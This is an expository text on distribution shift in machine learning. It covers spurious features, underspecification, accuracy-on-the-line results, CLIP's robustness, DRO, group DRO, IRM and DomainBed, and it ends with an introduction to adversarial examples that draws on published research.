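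Large networks do something similar with photographs. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and other colleagues combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the outline or the texture, people chose the outline about 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time. Texture predicts the label well in ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the usual test score does not reveal the network's reliance on it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other spurious features that researchers have found, including image backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical cues in medical data.

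Models trained on medical data can learn shortcuts that are hard to notice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other, so the hospital system was a strong predictor of disease. A network could identify the system from an X-ray almost perfectly. The pneumonia detector ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the two systems, but 82% of the time at a third hospital.

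In these examples, the training data favour the wrong feature, but they can also fail to favour any. Suppose that every 7 in training is on a blue form with a box for the date, and every 1 is on a white form without a box. The rules "7 if blue" and "7 if there is a box" both have zero risk under P, and no number of examples from P can separate them, even though they disagree on every blue form without a box.

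In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from P but differ in other ways that matter. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Across the copies, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on the ordinary test set and about 2.4 points on strongly pixelated images. Networks that diagnose eye disease from retinal photographs also agreed closely on familiar data but less closely on images from a camera type missing from the training set.

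The iid guarantee concerns only risk under P, so it applies equally to all 50 networks. If someone picks a network by its ordinary test score, its behaviour under Q is largely a matter of chance.

Underspecification may explain part of the wide range of scores on Camelyon17, but Miller and colleagues suggest that correlation between patches from the same slide or hospital also contributes. When they imitated this correlation in CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, the scores became more spread out. Similar copies in the training set had a much smaller effect.

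### Accuracy under Q often rises with accuracy under P

In theory, a model's accuracy under Q can fall anywhere in a wide range around its accuracy under P, but in practice the two are often closely related. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted accuracy under Q against accuracy under P. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation in accuracy under Q that the line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

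The line is straight only when each accuracy a is plotted as Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, ResNet-152 falls from 0.78 to 0.44 on this scale and AlexNet falls from 0.16 to −0.15, so their losses are nearly equal.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Give each predictor a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and suppose that the predictor classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

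accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the stretched scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill for every test set, so plotting predictors' accuracy on one test set against their accuracy on another gives a straight line, even when the two sets have different μ and σ. The formula assumes that a single number, skill, captures every difference between predictors, which holds only if the same images are hard for all of them.

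Varying the training set from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 moved models along the line but not above it. More data from P therefore raised accuracy under Q too, but the drop from P to Q was no smaller than the line predicts for a model with that accuracy under P.

*Accuracy on the Line* also explains why some shifts break the pattern. In its mathematical example, each class is a cloud of points and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a linear classifier relies on, so the shift does little to favour one classifier over another. The pattern can fail completely if somebody who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. It also fails if noise changes the shape of the clouds. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Gaussian noise gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

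### When the line breaks or slopes down

The line can slope downwards if the models differ in how much they rely on a spurious feature. The digit reader's colour rule is 95% accurate in the first office and 50% accurate in the second, while the stroke rule is 85% accurate in both. Selecting the rule by its accuracy under P would therefore favour the colour rule, which is less accurate under Q.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in several real datasets. They warn that researchers who keep only the models that do best under P will miss those that do best under Q, and may conclude that accuracy under P and accuracy under Q always rise together. Wrong training labels can also cause a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, prove for a linear classifier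 that noisy data can lead to a large error under Q when there are many nuisance features, which carry no information about the label. A model can use these features to fit the noise, and this has little effect on its accuracy until their values change.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that accuracy on shifted data rises with accuracy on the original data in most benchmarks because most of them lack the kind of shift that would break this pattern. If the background is as good a clue in the test set as it was in training, a model that relies on it loses no accuracy. The paper derives conditions under which a shift would expose that reliance and finds that few popular datasets meet them.

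Average accuracy may also hide the shift. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then searched for the largest set of images on which models with higher accuracy under P tended to do worse. In these sets, the correlation between accuracy under P and accuracy on the set is −0.3 or lower.

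| Test data | Images or comments in the subset | In the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 55,000 | 71,433 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 60,000 | 146,722 |
| Animals at a new camera location | 1,500 | 6,122 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 | 52,823 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 | 3,929 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset, which contains 77% of the images. The signs can differ because accuracy on the other 23% improves so much. If a new model is one point less accurate on the subset and ten points more accurate on the other images, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

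A search over so many images might find a set like this by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search. For the chest X-rays, they also checked that the result held when those models had an entirely different design. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the result.

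The search and the check used the same images, though, and it is hard to say what the selected images have in common. For example, one group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays. That difference is too small for a hospital to identify the affected patients in advance. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 means only that better models tend to do worse on the subset, so the best model is not necessarily the worst there. The published abstract says the rising line "can be" an artefact of averaging, which is more cautious than the preprint's "is often".

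A model that does well on one shifted test set may do poorly on another. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that, after removing the effect of accuracy under P, results on one pair of shifted test sets could correlate strongly while results on another pair correlated negatively. Predicting accuracy under Q from unlabelled data is not a reliable alternative, as *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups have strong spurious correlations.

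### What large pretraining sets change

Since 2021, the largest gains on natural shifts have come from training on far more varied data. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs (*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, 2026). It can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the task, by choosing the class name that best matches the image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP and compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The last two columns of the table, from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), are for a smaller CLIP model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on ImageNet.

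| Test images | ResNet-101 | Large CLIP, zero-shot | Smaller CLIP, zero-shot | Smaller CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 61.9% | 70.6% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | – | – |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be hard | 2.7% | 77.1% | 50.1% | 36.6% |

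(The last two test sets have only 200 classes, so their figures are comparable across a row but not with the rows above.)

CLIP and the ResNet are equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP loses about half as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and far less on ObjectNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier ResNet misclassified, which partly explains the ResNet's 2.7% accuracy on it.

Fine-tuning removes some of this advantage. The smaller CLIP gained 13 points on ImageNet but lost 12 on renditions and more than 13 on ImageNet-A. Its accuracy is now 10.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, the same drop as PNASNet's in 2019. Minimizing the loss on ImageNet appears to have moved the model back towards features that work best there. But this does not happen on every task. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet moved models along the existing line for satellite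 images but put them on a different line for camera traps, perhaps because ImageNet contains more camera angles than the camera-trap data.

Researchers disagree about whether these gains show robustness. CLIP's training images came from the internet, which has many sketches and paintings, so the training distribution P may now cover much of the shifted test distribution Q. If so, the density ratio in the earlier bound is no longer infinite, and that bound explains the gains without any new ability to handle unfamiliar data.

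Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images, not its use of language. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) then took a collection similar to CLIP's training data and removed images that closely resembled those in the test sets. A model trained on the rest kept most of CLIP's advantage, so near-copies are not the main explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) later separated natural photographs from renditions and trained CLIP models only on the photographs. These models did much worse on renditions, which suggests that much of CLIP's success depends on having seen the same styles in training.

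The dispute also affects how we should interpret newer tests. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models such as CLIP on the subsets of hospital and wildlife images where ordinary models got worse. The models' accuracy on these subsets still rose with their accuracy on images from the training hospitals and cameras. The researchers decline to call this robustness, because the models had not trained specifically on either group of images. Both groups may be equally unfamiliar to the models, or the models may have seen both, since many of the datasets are public.

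Which side is right may not matter for images that resemble those on the internet, but it matters more for hospital slides or factory parts. Radford, Kim and colleagues found that CLIP was 88% accurate on MNIST, which is worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. They found almost no similar handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, and concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of brittle generalization. Its training is instead meant to avoid the problem, in their view, by making nearly all data familiar.

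## Do training methods designed for shifted data do better?

CLIP's gains came from more varied training data. Another approach is to keep the data and change what the learner minimizes. Any such method must replace the iid assumption with another assumption about how Q relates to the training data, because without one the argument about the two worlds with reversed night labels applies. Several of these methods clearly beat ERM on rare groups of examples, if the training data include those groups and someone has labelled the groups. On kinds of data absent from training, carefully tuned ERM usually does about as well.

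### Minimizing the worst risk

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts with a set U of distributions that the predictor might meet in use. It chooses the predictor whose highest risk over this set is lowest:

min over f in H of [ max over Q in U of R_Q(f) ]

If Q is in U, the risk in use cannot exceed this worst-case value. This guarantee replaces the assumption that Q = P with the weaker assumption that Q is in U, so it depends heavily on the choice of U.

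One option is a divergence, which measures how strongly one distribution reweights another. In a simple case, U contains every distribution under which no event is more than 25 times as likely as under P. The worst of these puts all its weight on the 4% of examples with the highest loss. With the 0-1 loss, the worst-case error rate is therefore 25 times the ordinary error rate, up to a maximum of 100%. In the day-and-night example, it is 49.6% for predictor A and 100% for predictor B. DRO therefore chooses A, as ERM does, even though A has the higher error rate when half of the images are taken at night.

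Other divergences have the same problem, because the worst-case distribution moves weight to the examples the predictor gets wrong. With a smooth loss, DRO and ERM can produce different predictors, but DRO then gives the most weight to the examples with the highest losses, some of which may be mislabeled. Reweighting also cannot produce a night image if the training distribution has none.

Another option is to let U contain every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the training data. This set includes inputs that never occurred in training. If the loss changes by at most L when an example moves by one unit, the worst-case risk is at most L · r above the training loss, so the method favours predictors whose loss changes slowly as the input changes. (Limiting how far each example can move, instead of the average distance, leads to adversarial training.)

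Group DRO uses knowledge of what is likely to change. Somebody divides the training data into groups, such as day and night, and U contains every mixture of them. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk:

min over f in H of [ max over groups g of R_g(f) ]

Predictor A has a worst-group error rate of 60% and predictor B has a rate of 20%, so group DRO chooses B. It succeeds where the divergence failed because the distributions in U can now vary the share of night images but cannot give extra weight to only the images a predictor gets wrong.

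### How much protection, and at what price

Li and colleagues, whose Wasserstein bound for ERM appeared earlier, also prove bounds for Wasserstein DRO and for a newer method called robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the user chooses a tolerable loss τ instead of a distance r. The learner then looks for the predictor with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

R_Q(f) ≤ τ + k · W(Q, training data)

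The loss may rise above τ as Q moves away from the training data, but it should rise as slowly as possible. The following bounds on excess risk under Q omit the terms that do not depend on r or τ. W is the distance between P and Q.

| Method | Part due to the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L · W | none |
| DRO | L · (W − r), or zero if r is at least W | grows with r |
| Robust satisficing | k · W, with k at most L | grows with τ |

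The example that showed ERM's bound to be tight also shows the trade-off. Its loss is |1 − az|, with z = 1 in training and z = 3 in use. If z can be anything from −1 to 3, DRO with r = 2 has to allow for both extremes. Its worst-case loss is 1 + a, so it chooses a = 0. Robust satisficing with τ = 0.5 chooses a = 0.5.

| Method | a | Loss if nothing changes | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
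| ERM | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DRO, r = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust satisficing, τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both robust methods do better than ERM after the shift and worse without it. These results depend on the settings. For any r below 1, for example, DRO chooses a = 1, like ERM.

Li and colleagues therefore compare the two robust methods only when the user knows something about the shift. DRO has the better bound if the user knows the shift's size but not its direction, because r can be set to that size. Robust satisficing can have the better bound if the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. The bounds are upper limits on the loss, so a better bound does not prove a lower loss, but simulations of a simple stocking problem showed the same pattern.

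They also studied a company that stocks several locations before demand is known and covers shortages with transfers and emergency orders. Demand was then higher than in the past. When early orders were cheap, robust satisficing cost less than DRO if the company had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO eventually cost less when the company had overestimated the rise.

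### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For one of their datasets, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious feature. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

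The researchers keep a weight for each group while training a network. At every step they raise the weight of a group with high loss, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and then adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

The ResNet-50 results depend heavily on regularization, which here means anything that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. "Worst group" is the test accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

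| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard training, both networks classify every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The worst group's training loss is already close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to minimize. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for a similar reason. Worst-group test accuracy is low because the networks generalize poorly within that group.

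A strong L2 penalty narrows the gap but prevents the model from fitting every image. ERM then fits the rare group poorly, and worst-group accuracy falls to 36% even on the training images, while group DRO keeps it at 97.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brings no improvement without strong regularization, but their results support this on only two of their three datasets. On Waterbirds, group DRO without strong regularization scored 17 points higher than ERM on the worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the rarest group is blond men, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. On pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, where words like "never" are the spurious feature, the scores were 65.7% and 66.4%.

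Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group g, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This makes the learner fit small groups more closely. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

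A simpler way to use the same group labels is to sample every group equally often. The researchers tuned all three methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times. Worst-group accuracy was as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| Blond hair | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
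| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the two image tasks, most of the gain comes from equal sampling, and the further gain from group DRO is only about two standard errors or less. On the sentence pairs, equal sampling does not help at all, but group DRO gives a large gain. On Waterbirds, group DRO's average accuracy is 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know in advance which feature is spurious. It also assumes the test data are a mixture of the same groups.

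### Mechanisms and correlations

Researchers who favour causal models think that we can say more about which features will keep working. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations that record altitude A and average temperature T. We can write the joint distribution in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T)

The distribution of altitude, P(A), differs between Austria and Switzerland. But the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T | A), should be nearly the same in both countries, because it describes how altitude physically affects temperature. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature, P(A | T), may differ, because it also depends on how many stations are at each altitude. A model trained in one country to predict temperature from altitude should therefore work in the other, but one trained to predict altitude from temperature may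 not.

Schölkopf and colleagues call the general idea the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the world consists of separate mechanisms, each producing one variable from its causes, and changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Correlations are by-products of these mechanisms and can disappear when any of them changes. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that a small distribution change usually affects only a few mechanisms. If so, a predictor based on the causes of the label should keep working unless the mechanism that produces the label changes.

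Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, show how ERM can go wrong in this respect. Suppose that X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is

X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1)

If σ² is 10, the weight on X₂ is 0.91, because X₂ predicts Y more precisely than X₁ does. But X₂ is an effect of Y, so setting X₂ to a million leaves Y unchanged and makes the prediction wrong by about 900,000. The rule "predict X₁" has a higher risk in training, but it still works however X₂ changes.

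This causal approach is harder to apply to an image classifier, which receives pixels rather than ready-made variables such as altitude and temperature. It makes little sense to ask which pixels cause which. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that most work on causality starts with the causal variables already given. They propose a research programme, causal representation learning, which aims to discover such variables from raw data. Arjovsky and colleagues argue, more modestly, that a learner does not need the causal graph if it can find features whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions vary.

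It is also unclear which way causation runs in common tasks. Schölkopf has argued that a writer's decision to write a 7 causes the pixels, so reading digits means inferring a cause from its effects. A fictional student disagrees in the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. He says that people produce the labels by looking at the images, so the image is the cause and the label is the effect. P(y | x) would then be fairly stable, which could explain why ERM works so well on images that people have labelled. This argument doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled from a later biopsy, because nobody derived that label from the image.

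### Invariant risk minimization and the coloured digits

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires training data from several known environments, such as different hospitals. The learner looks for a representation Φ of the input for which one predictor w is the best in every training environment at once:

min over Φ and w of Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimizes R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the iid assumption with two others. The right features must have the same relation to the label in all environments, including new ones, and the training environments must differ enough to reveal which features these are. They therefore think that the shuffling that made MNIST a good iid benchmark discarded information about which relations vary between sources.

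The constraint is hard to enforce, so in practice the learner minimizes a sum with a penalty:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs a score, and w scales it. If the slope is not zero in some environment, changing w would lower the loss there, so the predictor is not the best one for that environment.

The best-known test uses coloured MNIST digits. The digits 0 to 4 get one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so a predictor that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green to match the resulting label, except in 20% of cases in the first training environment and 10% in the second. In the test environment, the colour doesn't match the label in 90% of cases.

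| Predictor | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (by calculation) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone, ideal | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. Even a classifier that uses both colour and shape cannot exceed 85% accuracy on new data from the training distribution, so ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% suggests that the network also memorized some of the random labels.

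To see what the IRM penalty does, take a rule that uses only colour and gives its answer a probability of 85%. It is overconfident in the first environment, where the colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where it is right 90% of the time, so the slope is not zero in either. A rule that uses the shape and gives its answer a probability of 75% has a slope of zero in both.

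The penalty needs a large weight λ to make a difference, though. With cross-entropy, the colour rule has a total loss of 0.85 and a total squared slope of only 0.015, while the shape rule has a loss of 1.12 and no penalty. The shape rule has a lower IRM objective than this colour rule only if λ is more than about 19.

Group DRO would not help if its groups were the two training environments, because the colour rule is right at least 80% of the time in each and the shape rule only 75%. If the groups were combinations of colour and label, similar to the Waterbirds groups, the colour rule would have a worst-group accuracy of zero. But defining those groups requires already knowing that colour is the problem, whereas IRM requires only knowing which environment each example came from.

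### Features that only look invariant

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when IRM finds the right features. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d others have a relation that varies. The input mixes all the features, and the learner has unlimited data from E environments.

If the mixing is linear and E is larger than d, IRM finds the invariant features, apart from exceptional cases. If E is at most d, the best solution to the IRM problem uses some of the varying features and fails in new environments.

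Training methods that look for invariant features can fail because several varying features can combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose that in one office the blueness of a form is strong evidence for a 7 and its brightness is weak evidence, while in another office the reverse is true. The sum of blueness and brightness may then be equally good evidence in both. Each environment adds one equation that the weights in such a combination must satisfy, and there is one weight per varying feature, so a solution generally exists unless there are more environments than varying features. The coloured digits have one varying feature and two training environments. A photograph may have hundreds of varying features, but few datasets have that many environments.

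When the mixing is non-linear, IRM may fail even with more training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to those seen in training and matches the ERM predictor on all others. Its IRM penalty is tiny because it differs from the invariant predictor on only a very small fraction of the training data. But in an environment far enough from all the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the relationship between the varying features and the label is also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

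This proves only that such a predictor scores nearly the same on the IRM objective as the right one, not that training will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that IRM should work if the training environments cover all the conditions in which the predictor will be used, but that ERM and DRO could then be expected to work just as well.

### Forty-five thousand networks

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalization, in which a model learns from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is tested on another. Their results were hard to compare because they had used different networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built a common test called DomainBed and ran nine methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

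They held out each domain in turn as the test domain. For every method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the methods on the test domains when the settings were chosen using held-out images from the training domains.

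| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | Camera traps | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 85.7% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 84.4% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 84.1% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |
| Mixup | 51.9% | 84.3% | 48.9% | 39.6% | 67.1% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 86.0% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |

(Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the network's internal features the same in every domain.)

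Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways they used to choose the settings. ERM also beat the best results they had found in the literature on four common datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). They note that the same changes might also improve other methods.

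IRM's advantage on the coloured digits disappeared in this test because of how the settings were chosen. On images from the original training environments, a network that uses colour can reach 85% accuracy, while one that uses shape can reach only 75%, so choosing the most accurate network on those images means choosing one that relies on colour. When the researchers instead chose settings using labelled images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on the coloured digits and ERM scored 58.5%. But when they chose settings the same way on the other six datasets, ERM was 1.8 points ahead on average. Anyone who has labelled images from the test domain could also train on them directly.

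The low score for group DRO does not contradict the results on Waterbirds, where the training set contains all four groups. Group DRO assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of the training groups. DomainBed used the training domains as groups, and the test domain is not a mixture of them.

In September 2021, *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, which proposes a competing method, reported that the published DomainBed code and random seeds did not reproduce the published results because they led to different settings in the random search. Individual figures therefore cannot be checked exactly, but this does not show that another random draw would change the ranking. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found that existing methods for distribution shift did not eliminate the drop in performance on new data in WILDS.

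ERM may also do well on such benchmarks because spurious features often remain useful in the test domain, the problem raised in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Pretraining also complicates the results. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) divided the test images in DomainBed's datasets by how well a pretrained model already matched them with their class names. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest.

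### Retraining the last layer, or adding data

A classifier trained with ERM may rely on the background even though it has also learned features that identify the bird. Its last layer linearly combines the features from the earlier layers, and perhaps only this last layer gives the background too much weight.

The digit reader with coloured forms is a small example. In training, a blue form adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, to the score for a 7, and a white form subtracts 2.9. A stroke adds ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.1, and a missing stroke subtracts 1.5. Colour therefore decides every case where the two disagree. If we keep the same two features but refit the weights on data where half of the 1s and half of the 7s are on blue forms, the weight for colour falls to zero and the weights for the stroke stay the same. The error rate in the second office then falls from 50% to 15%.

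Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained large networks by ordinary ERM, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on a small held-out dataset with balanced groups. This matched or outperformed the best specialised methods on standard tests of spurious features, including Waterbirds, with a small fraction of the computation. Their result suggests that ERM often learns the right features but weights them badly. However, last-layer retraining requires some data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and it cannot restore a feature that the network never learned.

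Data of that kind could also have gone into the original training set. Suppose the coloured digits had a third training environment of the same size, with colours assigned at random. Over all three environments, colour would predict the label correctly 73.3% of the time and shape 75% of the time. The Bayes classifier for the combined data would therefore predict from shape whenever the two disagreed. With enough data, plain ERM would approach 75% accuracy in the test environment, better than the 66.9% that IRM achieved without the third environment.

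Random recolouring of the images would have a similar effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way of removing features, which helps if its designer happens to remove the spurious ones. They also say that in practice the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

The best-supported advantage over ERM is higher worst-group accuracy when the groups are known and all occur in the training data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) compared group DRO and other specialised methods with simply balancing the groups, either by leaving out examples from large groups or by giving small ones more weight. Balancing was about as accurate overall, and faster. They found that group labels mattered more for choosing which trained model to use than for training.

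## Why can a perturbation too small to see change a prediction?

Most of the shifts discussed so far arose without anyone trying to fool a particular model. Someone who does try can make an accurate classifier wrong on almost every input, with changes that people hardly notice. To create such an input, called an adversarial example, they search for a slight change that makes the model misclassify the input but leaves its correct label the same.

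### The first reports

Two groups described such attacks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked in computer security, where malware writers have a reason to alter a file until a detector accepts it. They started from a malicious PDF file and used the gradient of the detector's score to decide what to change. PDF files suit this attack because objects are easy to add to them. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector. The survey also credits this work with the first evidence that such attacks work against non-linear malware detectors. Attacks on neural networks succeeded mainly when the search also avoided regions with few known examples. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a simpler demonstration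 from the paper by Biggio and colleagues, in which an older type of classifier classified an altered 3 as a 7, although people could still recognize the 3.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for images. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

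Finding the smallest perturbation r that makes a network predict a chosen label l is hard, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead minimizes a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for l. This method worked for every image and network tested. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and the network labelled all the altered pictures in the paper's illustration "ostrich".

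Random noise has a far smaller effect. The next table shows results for a small network that classified all its unaltered training digits correctly.

| Change to the digits | Average size per pixel | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.058 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |

Adversarial examples also transfer from one model to another. The small network misclassified 20% of the examples made for a slightly larger one. Even networks trained on separate halves of the data shared many errors, so these errors cannot all be specific to one training run.

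### Ten thousand weak features

Changes that are individually negligible can together have a large effect. Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and each input has 10,000 independent features. Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

A single feature is almost useless because its sign matches y only 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all the features has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, so its sign is wrong only if the sum falls at least three standard deviations from its mean in the direction opposite to y. Predicting the sign of the sum is therefore right 99.87% of the time. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and ERM over linear classifiers approaches its accuracy with enough data.

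Now suppose an attacker moves every feature by 0.06 against the label. Each change is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation, but all 10,000 push the sum in the same direction, by 600 in total. The mean of the sum goes from 300y to −300y, and the rule is right only 0.13% of the time.

If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.06, the changes mostly cancel. They typically alter the sum by about 6 instead of 600, and the rule is still right 99.86% of the time. A typical input has a sum of 300, so its prediction would change only if at least three quarters of the tosses went against the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so testing the rule with random noise would not reveal the weakness.

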